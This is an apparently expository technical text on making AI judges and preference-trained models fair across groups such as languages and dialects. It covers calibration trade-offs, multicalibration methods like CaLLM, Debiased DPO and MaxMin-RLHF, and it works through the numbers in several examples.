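A rule that treats a reply as unsafe once 30% of raters object needs an accurate estimate of the share who object. If an AI judge estimates 0.3 both for English replies that 30% of raters object to and for Swahili replies that 50% object to, the rule protects English speakers better. Calibration within groups removes this difference. It requires that, for every group and every probability p, humans agree in a share p of the group's items to which the judge gives p.

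This is a stronger requirement than a mean error of zero for each group. Suppose a judge compares pairs of Swahili answers and always gives one answer in each pair a 0.9 probability of being preferred, but people prefer that answer only 60% of the time. When the judge gives the first answer 0.9, the probability is 0.3 too high. When it gives the first answer 0.1, people prefer that answer 40% of the time, so the probability is 0.3 too low. If the two cases are equally common, the mean error for Swahili is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. Calibration would change the 0.9 to 0.6 and the 0.1 to 0.4.

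### What calibration can't be combined with

Much of the theory grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because its errors tended to overstate the risk for African American defendants and understate it for white defendants. Other analysts replied that its estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups.

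Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed how both claims could be true. They considered three conditions on scores that estimate the chance of some outcome:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out to have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out not to have it also get the same average score in each group.

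They proved that scores can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with the outcome). Scores can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

The theorem applies to AI judges if the outcome is whether people consider an answer good. Suppose a judge scores every answer either 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated in languages A and B, but the answers in language B are worse.

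| Language | Answers scored 0.8 | Good answers | Average score of good answers | Average score of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| B | 25% | 35% | 0.54 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.8 means the same thing in both languages. But good answers in language B score 0.14 lower on average than good answers in language A, because a larger share of them are scored 0.2.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. For a calibrated judge and a group with base rate μ,

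1 − (average score of good answers) = ((1 − μ) / μ) × (average score of bad answers)

The multiplier is 1 for language A and 1.86 for language B, so the two languages can have the same pair of averages only if good answers always score 1 and bad ones always score 0.

Equal error rates also conflict with calibration. In an earlier example, a judge approved 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones in both a large group and a small one. Because a larger share of the small group's answers were good, 96% of its approved answers were good, compared with 75% in the large group.

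Pleiss and colleagues asked whether a calibrated judge could also meet one equal-error condition, such as the same average score for good answers in both groups. It sometimes can, but only by making the scores less informative for the group that the judge serves better. Their method replaces a random selection of that group's scores with the group's base rate. In the example, it would replace 76% of language A's scores with 0.5. Good answers would then average 0.54 in both languages, but no score in language B would improve, and the gap between the languages' average scores for bad answers would grow from 0.07 to 0.21. The method fails if the worse-served group's error is larger than the other group's would be with every score replaced.

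These results concern scores, and decisions based on them can behave differently. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) finds that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates.

Researchers also disagree about whether unequal errors are unfair. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were as good as they could be, although they gave sunny days a much higher chance of rain in the first city than in the second. Supporters of equal error rates sometimes favor them as a way to compensate a group for past discrimination.

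Calibration seems the more useful goal for judges that grade AI systems. If a system really writes worse answers in Telugu than in French, its developer needs the scores to show it.

### Finding and patching the worst group

Calibration for a few broad groups still allows discrimination inside them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The estimate is perfectly calibrated for the community, but the lender turns away the members who would have repaid.

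Their remedy, multicalibration, requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, after excluding at most a fraction α of S, the remaining members with any given score v have an average true probability within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on a collection C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C.

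An algorithm can reach this state by repeatedly patching the scores:

1. Divide the scores into bands.
2. In each group and band, compare the average score with the human labels.
3. Choose the group and band with the largest violation, which is the squared gap multiplied by the share of items affected, and shift all its scores by the gap.
4. Repeat until no violation exceeds the tolerance.

The original algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, corrects any violation it finds. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) uses the version above, which corrects the worst violation first.

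Suppose half of all answers are in a dialect, half are about maths, and a quarter are both. People accept 90% of the dialect maths answers and 50% of the rest, but the judge gives every answer 0.5. The three groups in the collection are dialect answers, maths answers and all answers.

| Step | Dialect maths | Other dialect | Other maths | Remaining answers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
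| People's acceptance rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Judge's scores at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Add 0.2 to dialect answers scored 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Add 0.2 to maths answers scored 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Subtract 0.2 from dialect answers scored 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Correcting the average bias would add 0.1 to every score, leaving dialect maths answers 0.3 too low and all the others 0.1 too high. Three patches correct all the scores, even though dialect maths isn't a group in the collection. The first patch gives dialect answers a different score from the rest, which lets the second patch adjust dialect maths answers separately.

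The process must stop because each patch lowers the average squared error by the share of items affected times the squared gap. The first patch covers half the answers and closes a gap of 0.2, so it lowers the error by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so only a limited number of patches can close gaps larger than the tolerance. If the smallest group makes up a share γ of the items, this limit grows as 1/(α⁴γ).

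For the same reason, patching for the groups doesn't reduce overall accuracy. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the procedure can only lower the squared loss, though it makes the predictor more complicated. To score new items, a developer keeps the patches in a list and applies them in order, as in the experiments in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024).

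### How many labels small groups need

All of this assumes that the algorithm knows the true gaps, whereas in practice it estimates them from human labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a sample of roughly

log|C| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

labels is enough, where |C| is the number of groups. Adding groups is cheap, because going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm. Including smaller groups is expensive. If the smallest group's share falls from 10% to 1%, the guarantee needs about 32 times as many labels. Halving the permitted error, α, takes about 45 times as many.

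These label counts are sufficient, and easy cases may need far fewer. But researchers have also proved that some cases need many labels whatever the method. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives a minimum number of samples that applies even when there are few groups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends this kind of result to more complicated predictions and shows that an error of ε can require about ε^−(k+2) samples, where k measures how complicated the prediction is. When k is 1 or more, halving the error can take at least eight times as many samples.

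Dividing scores into bands adds to the sampling noise that already affects group corrections. With ten bands, the earlier 5% group, which has 25 labels, would have only two or three per band.

### A calibrated judge that can't tell good answers from bad

Suppose people consider 60% of answers good in both English and Swahili. In English, the judge gives half the answers 0.9 and half 0.3, and people consider 90% of the first group and 30% of the second good. The judge can barely read Swahili, so it gives every Swahili answer 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated in both languages, and its average score is right in both.

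The judge ranks a good English answer above a bad one about 81% of the time, counting each tie as half correct. In Swahili every pair is a tie, so the figure is 50%. If a developer keeps only answers that score above 0.7, half the English answers pass and no Swahili answers do, although the answers are equally good in both languages.

Adding finer groups to the collection sometimes helps. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a group in which half the members are certain to have the outcome and the other half certain not to. A score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated on the whole group but badly wrong on each half. If the collection includes the two halves, the algorithm has to give them different scores.

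It can do so only if something in the data identifies the halves. When neither the judge's score nor any recorded feature distinguishes good Swahili answers from bad ones, there is no group to correct. For the safety research proposals that most models ranked near chance, calibration could only lower a model's stated confidence to about 0.5, as a warning not to rely on it.

### Treating each bias as a group

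*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* applies multicalibration to AI judges with a method called CaLLM. The method treats each known bias as miscalibration on a group of comparisons. Length bias, for example, appears as too much confidence in the first answer when that answer is longer. Within each band of confidence, the method compares the judge's average confidence in the first answer with the share of people who prefer that answer, and the largest gap in any band is the judge's bias on that group.

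CaLLM takes the judge's stated confidence that people will prefer the first answer, along with embeddings of both answers, which are lists of numbers representing their content and style. It subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. A program called MCGrad then uses decision trees to find regions of these numbers and the confidence scores where the judge's confidence differs from human labels, and corrects the scores there. The developer doesn't have to specify any groups. The method doesn't change the judge itself, so it also works with models available only through an online service.

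The main theorem limits the bias that can remain on a group g, including one that nobody specified:

bias on g ≤ the largest value, over confidence bands I, of [α·τ + P(I) × (λφ + ψχ)] / P(g and I)

P(I) is the share of comparisons in band I, and P(g and I) is the share that are in both the band and the group. The other terms are:

- α·τ, the violation that the multicalibration still permits, where τ allows for chance variation.
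- λ, the part of the judge's error that the embeddings and confidence scores don't capture.
- φ, the part of group membership that they don't capture.
- ψ, the error in MCGrad's approximation of the part of group membership that they do capture.
- χ, a limit on the captured error that remains after correction.

If the embeddings capture all of the judge's error, λ is zero and φ doesn't matter. Because the method multiplies the terms in pairs, it can correct a group that it can't identify. On one dataset, MCGrad's trees could predict the position group from these inputs only half the time, no better than chance, yet CaLLM reduced the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%.

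If the embeddings miss both the error and the group, a judge can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about the group. The proof uses a judge that always gives 0.5 and embeddings that are the same for every comparison. For a group with share p and an unrecovered term λφ = ρ, the remaining bias is exactly ρ/p, for any ρ up to half the smaller of p and 1 − p.

If a group makes up 5% of the data and the unrecovered term is 0.02, the remaining bias is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. This happens, for example, when the judge always gives 0.5 but people prefer the first answer in 90% of the group's comparisons and about 48% of the others. The overall rate is 50%, so the judge appears unbiased on average. In a group that makes up half the data, the same unrecovered term would leave a bias of only 0.04.

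The developer can solve this problem by adding a column that records whether each comparison belongs to the group. φ and ψ then become zero, and only the permitted violation remains. This violation is still larger for small groups. If all of a group's comparisons fall in one band, it can be as large as α/(2√p), which is 0.7α for a group that makes up half the data and 2.2α for one that makes up 5%.

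Another theorem gives the conditions under which the correction makes the judge more accurate. For example, if the corrected scores reverse a tenth of the judge's choices and people agree with the new choices 60% of the time, the judge's accuracy on those comparisons rises from 40% to 60%, which raises its overall accuracy by 2 percentage points. Imperfect multicalibration reduces the guaranteed gain, possibly to zero.

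### Results on five datasets

The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge and compared CaLLM with the judge's raw confidence and four existing corrections. The first correction averages the judge's confidence over both orders of the answers, the second interleaves the two answers in a single prompt, the third learns an adjustment from swapped orders, and the fourth is the length control developed for AlpacaEval.

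CaLLM reduced the raw judge's error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best figures among the other corrections were about 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and the three exceptions were in the two smallest datasets.

The table shows the results for length bias, with the error as a percentage for the worst length group, and for accuracy.

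| Dataset | Comparisons | Error, raw judge | Error, CaLLM | Error, CaLLM with groups named | Accuracy, raw judge | Accuracy, CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 63% | 69% |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 63% | 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 64% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 86% | 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 79% | 81% |

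Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. With this judge, naming the groups lowered the error for every bias and dataset, and it cut the length error by about 32% on average. Naming the groups didn't always help in follow-up tests. With a smaller Qwen judge, the position error on MT-Bench rose from 11.8% to 12.0%. With embeddings from a different model, the family error rose on RewardBench and MT-Bench, though these increases were small enough to be due to chance.

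The other four corrections were designed for particular biases, so methods that fit one curve to human labels and apply it to every score are a more relevant comparison for mean-level correction. CaLLM had a lower error than two such methods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, in all 14 combinations. It was also more accurate on every dataset. On PKU, for instance, it was right 69% of the time, while the other two were each right 64% of the time.

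However, correcting within groups did not always improve results. Two other multicalibration methods, which formed groups by clustering the texts, were about as accurate as the shared curves and often had larger errors on the two smallest datasets. So much of CaLLM's advantage seems to depend on how MCGrad searches for groups. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from learning what people like, because CaLLM trained on four fifths of each dataset. For PKU, that was about 59,000 human labels, which few developers would have.

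MT-Bench is closer to ordinary practice, with fewer than 600 comparisons for training, and the improvement there was small. The remaining length error of 13.5% wasn't strong evidence of miscalibration, because a sample that small could produce it by chance. By the same test, the raw judge also showed no strong evidence of any of the three biases on MT-Bench. A small group can pass a test like this because it has too few labels to reveal an error.

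### Groups that CaLLM didn't test

The experiments defined the named groups by which answer came first, which was longer and which model family wrote the answers. They didn't measure the error for any language, dialect or group of people. Chatbot Arena and PPE both contain prompts in several languages, so researchers could use the same data to measure the error by language.

CaLLM also lowered errors on 1,000 groups that nobody had chosen in advance. Its error was the lowest on four of the five datasets, with a median reduction of about 52% from the raw judge. But the researchers formed these groups from embeddings of the prompts and answers, so the groups reflected differences that embeddings can represent. The result provides little evidence about people whose preferences can't be detected from the text.

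The paper acknowledges that its guarantees weaken for rare groups, whose errors are also harder to estimate. It warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the labelled data and that it inherits the limitations of the human labels.

PKU has two human labels for each pair of answers, one for the more helpful answer and one for the safer answer. The experiments used only the helpfulness label. A judge that matches that label perfectly in every group could still choose the wrong answer for someone who cares more about safety, just as a calibrated judge can fail a minority with opposed values.

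### When ordinary calibration is enough

Independent experiments suggest that multicalibration isn't always necessary. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran about 40,000 experiments on eight datasets. They used tabular data, images and text, with models ranging from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. They found that models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be relatively well calibrated within groups too.

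*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, on some tasks, Hansen and colleagues got better results within groups from ordinary calibration than from setting aside part of the data for multicalibration, which leaves less to train the model. The ordinary methods included isotonic regression, which fits a single rising curve from old scores to new ones. Losing training data matters less for an AI judge, since a developer usually starts with a finished model and collects human labels only to correct it.

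The type of shared curve also matters. In one test on US census data in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression lowered the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, raised it to 0.406. A correction that improves the average may still make results worse for the groups.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also found a case in which an uncorrected model's error was already low, leaving little to improve, but multicalibration generally lowered the error. CaLLM's results fit this pattern, since the raw judge was poorly calibrated.

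It seems sensible to try one calibration curve for all groups first, measure the error that remains in each group, and correct individual groups only if that error is large. But this requires knowing which items belong to which group.

### Groups known only through a guess

Developers often have no record of a writer's dialect, ethnicity or first language. They can train a classifier to guess it from other information and use the guesses as proxy groups. Bharti and colleagues show how much protection this gives. If a proxy misclassifies a share e of all items, then

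error on the true group ≤ error on the proxy group + min(e, √(M × e))

where M is the model's average squared error over everyone. Nobody needs to know an individual's true group to calculate this limit, only how often the proxy is wrong. Multicalibrating the model on the proxy groups can then lower the limit.

Bharti and colleagues tested the method by hiding race or sex from models trained on census data, and hiding both from models trained on chest X-rays. The table shows the limit on the worst error for any true group for one kind of model, a decision tree.

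| Task | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income above $50,000 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Predicting public health insurance | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Detecting fluid around the lungs | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Two other X-ray models started with limits of 0.11 and 0.12, and patching them made almost no difference. Their error on the proxy groups was only about 0.03, so most of the limit came from uncertainty about who belonged to each group.

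The limits are much weaker for small groups than they look, because the errors are weighted by each group's share of the data. A group that makes up 5% of the data can't have a weighted error above 0.05, however inaccurate the model is for that group. A limit of 0.13 therefore guarantees nothing for any group that makes up less than 13% of the data.

A limit calculated for one small group can be tighter, but it may still allow a large error. Suppose a proxy for a group that makes up 5% of items misclassifies 2% of all items, and the model has no error on the proxy group. The limit is 0.02, and dividing it by the group's share gives an average error of up to 0.4 for its members. The 2% error rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that assigned nobody to the group would be wrong only 5% of the time.

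Proxies for language and dialect can fail on the texts where they matter most, as the language detector described earlier did on text mixing Hindi and English. Bharti and colleagues warn that proxies can also compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and recommend using them only to assess and promote fairness.

Proxies for people's values would be harder to build. People in the same demographic group disagreed with each other in DICES-350, so even a perfect guess at someone's group would do little to predict their views.

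## Training a model on corrected AI feedback

Training on AI feedback depends on how the answers to the same prompt compare with each other, so only some of the errors left after correcting the average bias change what the trained model writes.

### Which errors reach the model

Training raises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting version, the reference model. If this works perfectly, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

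π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability, r(x, y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the limit. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The weights are e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the trained model gives the first answer 73% of the time. Adding 2 to both rewards multiplies both weights and Z(x) by e², so the figure stays at 73%. Each prompt has its own Z(x), so the added number can differ between prompts and still cancel. Adding 1 to the second reward alone would make the two answers equally likely.

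This is why subtracting the same number from every reward has no effect on training, and why a fixed penalty on one language cancels out as long as all answers to a prompt are in the same language. That penalty would still distort a ranking of systems tested on different mixes of languages.

The offset affects training again if the model can answer a prompt in more than one language. An error of e in one answer's reward multiplies the odds of the model giving that answer rather than another by exp(e/β). If a judge overrates Hindi answers by half a point and a bilingual user would accept either language, the odds of a Hindi answer rise by a factor of 1.65 when β is 1, and by almost 150 when β is 0.1. The offset also affects training if a developer first discards answers below a fixed score.

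Differences in spread don't cancel either. If a judge that reads Swahili poorly scores two answers 0.5 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, the trained model gives the better answer only 62% of the time. The model therefore learns less from feedback in Swahili, and no offset can fix that. It also learns errors that favour one kind of answer, such as the preference for replies in mainstream English over African American English.

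### How Debiased DPO works

A useful correction for training has to change how answers compare. Xia and colleagues do this by correcting the training objective itself. Their main method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

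The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the comparison. The reward gap between the two answers is then

m = β log[π(y1 | x) / π_ref(y1 | x)] − β log[π(y2 | x) / π_ref(y2 | x)]

The DPO loss, written ℓ, is −log σ(m) if the rater chose answer 1 and −log σ(−m) if the rater chose answer 2. Reducing it makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the reference model.

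Debiased DPO needs a large set of N pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of n pairs with both an AI label and a human one:

1. Calculate the average loss on the large set, using the AI labels.
2. On the small set, calculate the loss once with the AI labels and once with the human labels, and average the difference.
3. Subtract that difference from the first average.
4. Train the model to minimise the result.

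In symbols, the corrected loss is

(1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)]

The weight w is 1 if the same model wrote the answers in the human-labelled and AI-labelled sets. Otherwise, it gives more influence to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. The method applies the idea of prediction-powered inference to a training loss instead of an average score.

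Pairs on which the judge and the human agree contribute nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the two losses differ by m or −m, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. Each disagreement therefore pushes the model towards the human's choice, and the push doesn't weaken as the model changes.

### More than subtracting a mean

Suppose every pair contains a formal answer and a plain one, with 90% of the pairs in English and 10% in Swahili. The table shows how often people and the judge prefer the formal answer, and what two corrections would do with unlimited human labels.

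| Language | People | Judge | After subtracting the mean error | After Debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| Swahili | 40% | 80% | 76% | 40% |

Subtracting the judge's mean error of 4 percentage points barely helps Swahili. Debiased DPO restores the human figure in both languages because the model minimises the loss for each kind of pair that it can tell apart. On Swahili pairs, the AI labels alone would move the model towards 80%, and the disagreements with people lower that target by 40 points. This works without anyone naming Swahili as a group, and it applies equally to anything else visible in the prompt or the answers, including dialect, topic and length.

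This depends on having enough labels of the right kind. With 25 human-labelled Swahili pairs, the corrected figure of 40% would have a standard error of about 13 points if the judge's choices were unrelated to people's. With only five pairs, if the judge chose the formal answer every time and people chose the plain one, the estimated error would be 100 points and the correction would overshoot to a share of −20%. The loss would then have no minimum for those pairs, so training would keep pushing the model away from formal Swahili until something else stopped it.

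Xia and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained model's reward can fall below that of the best possible model. The limit shrinks as either set of labels grows, and it is lower when the judge and people seldom disagree. But it applies to the average over all prompts. An average loss of 0.01 could mean a loss of 0.2 for a group that supplies 5% of the prompts and no loss for anyone else.

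Their second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the reference model's, without assuming that a Bradley–Terry reward explains people's choices. In each round, the new model writes one answer per prompt, the reference model writes two, and the judge compares them. DIPO then subtracts the judge's error, estimated from human-labelled pairs with more weight on those that resemble what the two models would write, and updates the new model.

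### Results, but none by group

Xia and colleagues imitated biased AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the preferences in a set they treated as correct. They then restored the correct label for a random fifth of all the pairs. The table gives the trained models' win rates. The comparison is with the reference model for positive film reviews and with answers from the datasets for the other two tasks.

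| Method and task | Mixed labels, no correction | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| DPO, summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DPO, dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DIPO, film reviews | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| DIPO, summaries | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| DIPO, dialogue | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |

Debiased DPO recovered most of the lost performance on all three tasks, and DIPO recovered less. The tests flipped labels at random, which weakens every preference alike. A 70% preference becomes a 54% preference for the same answer, whatever the language or style. The tests therefore show that the methods can remove noise from the labels, but they provide little evidence about whether the methods can correct a judge that is biased against one group.

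A more realistic test used a small Qwen model as the judge and a much larger one in place of human raters. The two agreed on 62.4% of pairs. Debiased DPO raised the win rate in dialogue from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model supplied all the labels. The errors in this test came from the judge itself, so they could have been systematic, but the results again combine all prompts.

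A search found no experiment that trains a model on debiased AI feedback and reports the outcome by group. Some common datasets would rule out part of that analysis because they don't record which rater made each choice. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reports this gap in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, the source of the dialogue data. Safe RLHF and WebGPT, two other well-known collections, have the same gap.

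Researchers could run the experiment with Community Alignment, which records who the raters are. They could hide most of the human choices and have an AI judge label those pairs. They could then train one model with the correction and one without, and compare how often raters in each country prefer each model's answers.

### One reward for raters who disagree

Even with unlimited human labels, Debiased DPO restores only the share of raters who prefer each answer. Like the calibrated judge in the 70/30 example, it can't serve the minority if nothing in the prompt identifies them.

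In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward, fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives.

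The Borda count differs from majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's, and the reward that best fits these shares, with C's reward set to zero.

| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
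| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

Most raters prefer A to B, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, the trained model would give B, the minority's first choice, about 95% of the time. If C had not been an option, the model would give A about 98% of the time. Whether a single reward serves a minority can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw.

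Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If including the information inconveniences each of 80 students by 1 point and benefits each of the other 20 by 10 points, it adds 120 points in total. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so training removes it.

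More data can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value using comparisons with hidden context. They also show that the ordinary method's fitted reward does rank answers this way if the hidden part of each answer's value varies randomly in the same way for every answer. So careless mistakes that fall equally on all answers do little harm, but a group with consistent preferences of its own can change the ranking.

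The correction can do better if the prompt includes the relevant context. For example, if a student mentions a low income, the model can learn a different answer for that prompt. Students who don't mention it get the answer that suits the pooled data.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. The pooled preference is an average weighted by group size. For a group with share p, it differs from the group's own preference by (1 − p) times the gap between that group and everyone else. The same expression gives the error left by a mean-level correction. If 80% of the majority and 20% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population choose an answer, the pooled figure is 74%, which is 54 points above the minority's. They use this difference to prove a minimum loss of reward for the group, which rises as the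 group gets smaller or its preferences get more distinctive.

A group's loss is measured against a model trained for that group alone. If two groups want incompatible answers to the same prompt, no shared model could match that standard for both, however many reward functions its developers fitted.

### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-4 playing raters from two groups. They varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column gives the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

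| Ratio | Majority | Minority | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the reward model is wrong about the minority's preferences more than half the time. But its accuracy on a random sample of everyone would be almost the same as with balanced groups.

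The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, has two stages. The first learns a separate reward model for each group without demographic data. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. In the simulation, four rounds sorted all the raters correctly. This stage requires data that show which choices came from the same rater. The second stage trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

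For one pair of groups, the resulting model beat the original 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. A model trained on a single reward with ten-to-one data beat the original 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively. The separate rewards seem to have come from balanced data, so the fairer comparison is a single reward trained on balanced data, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. The majority did no worse with separate rewards in either comparison, but each figure comes from only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points.

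Both groups can gain only when one answer can please both. In an earlier test with the small model GPT-2, 80% of the data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with the single reward produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones that satisfied both groups.

When the groups want opposite answers, training for the worst-off group makes the majority worse off. In the 70/30 example, the trained model gives each answer half the time, so each group gets its choice 50% of the time. The share of people satisfied falls from 70% to 50%, which is lower than the 58% from choosing answers in proportion to the split.

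Small minorities also cause a statistical problem, because each group's reward depends on that group's labels alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review test with a minority that shared part of the majority's taste. As the minority shrank from 20% of the data to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.67 to 0.59, while a model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81. The paper's alternative learns shared features from everyone's choices and only the weights on those features from each group. It scored 0.72 with a 20% minority and 0.69 with a 1% minority.

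Borrowing from the majority helped less when the minority had more data of its own. On school maths problems, where the minority preferred answers that ask guiding questions, the shared method scored 0.29 against 0.14 with a 5% minority, but 0.27 against 0.30 with a 20% minority. Shrinking group corrections towards a common one has the same drawback.

Offsets matter again when a model is trained for the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues note that choices between answers determine each group's reward only up to a constant. Adding 10 to every reward for one group changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes that group look well served, so the training would give it no weight. Their method avoids this by restricting the form of the rewards.

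### Telling the model which group it is answering

A model that knows the user's group can give different groups different answers, which removes much of the conflict between their preferences. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add the group to each prompt and train directly on comparisons. At each step, the method measures the loss on an example from one group and increases that group's weight, by more if the loss is large. Groups with persistently high losses come to dominate the updates.

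The method was tested on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's small model Gemma 2B. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between the best and worst. The two countries that started out worst were the second and fifth in the data. If the data follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 questions, while China had only 309, so giving extra weight to small groups would have missed the problem. In a separate simulation, weighting by group size alone did worse than weighting by loss.

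Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that such methods often improve results for the worst-served group but worsen them on average or for the best-served group, and their method includes a setting to adjust this tradeoff. The method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. Using it also requires knowing each rater's group.

A model can serve a group well and still have a high loss on it if the group's members disagree. The lowest possible average DPO loss is about 0.33 for a group that splits 90/10 on every question and 0.67 for one that splits 60/40. Training that gives more weight to groups with higher loss would keep shifting weight from the first group to the second, even after the model had learned everything it could about the second.

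### Evening out the reward model

Two other methods change the reward model before anyone trains a language model with it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, first checked how often nine reward models agreed with PRISM participants about which of two replies was better. Agreement differed between the best- and worst-matched groups by up to 5.6 percentage points for gender and up to 16.1 for religion. Some religious groups are small, so chance probably widened the largest gaps.

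Their repair, called FaRM, uses answers to controversial questions that a language model wrote from the viewpoints of different groups. It trains the reward model to reward these answers more equally, with a penalty for changing the model too much. For a reward model built on Llama 3.2, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 points to 3.1, but accuracy on a standard test also fell, from 91.6% to 81.8% for ordinary chat and from 92.7% to 87.5% for safety. The gap shrank by a similar amount for a smaller Gemma model, which lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy.

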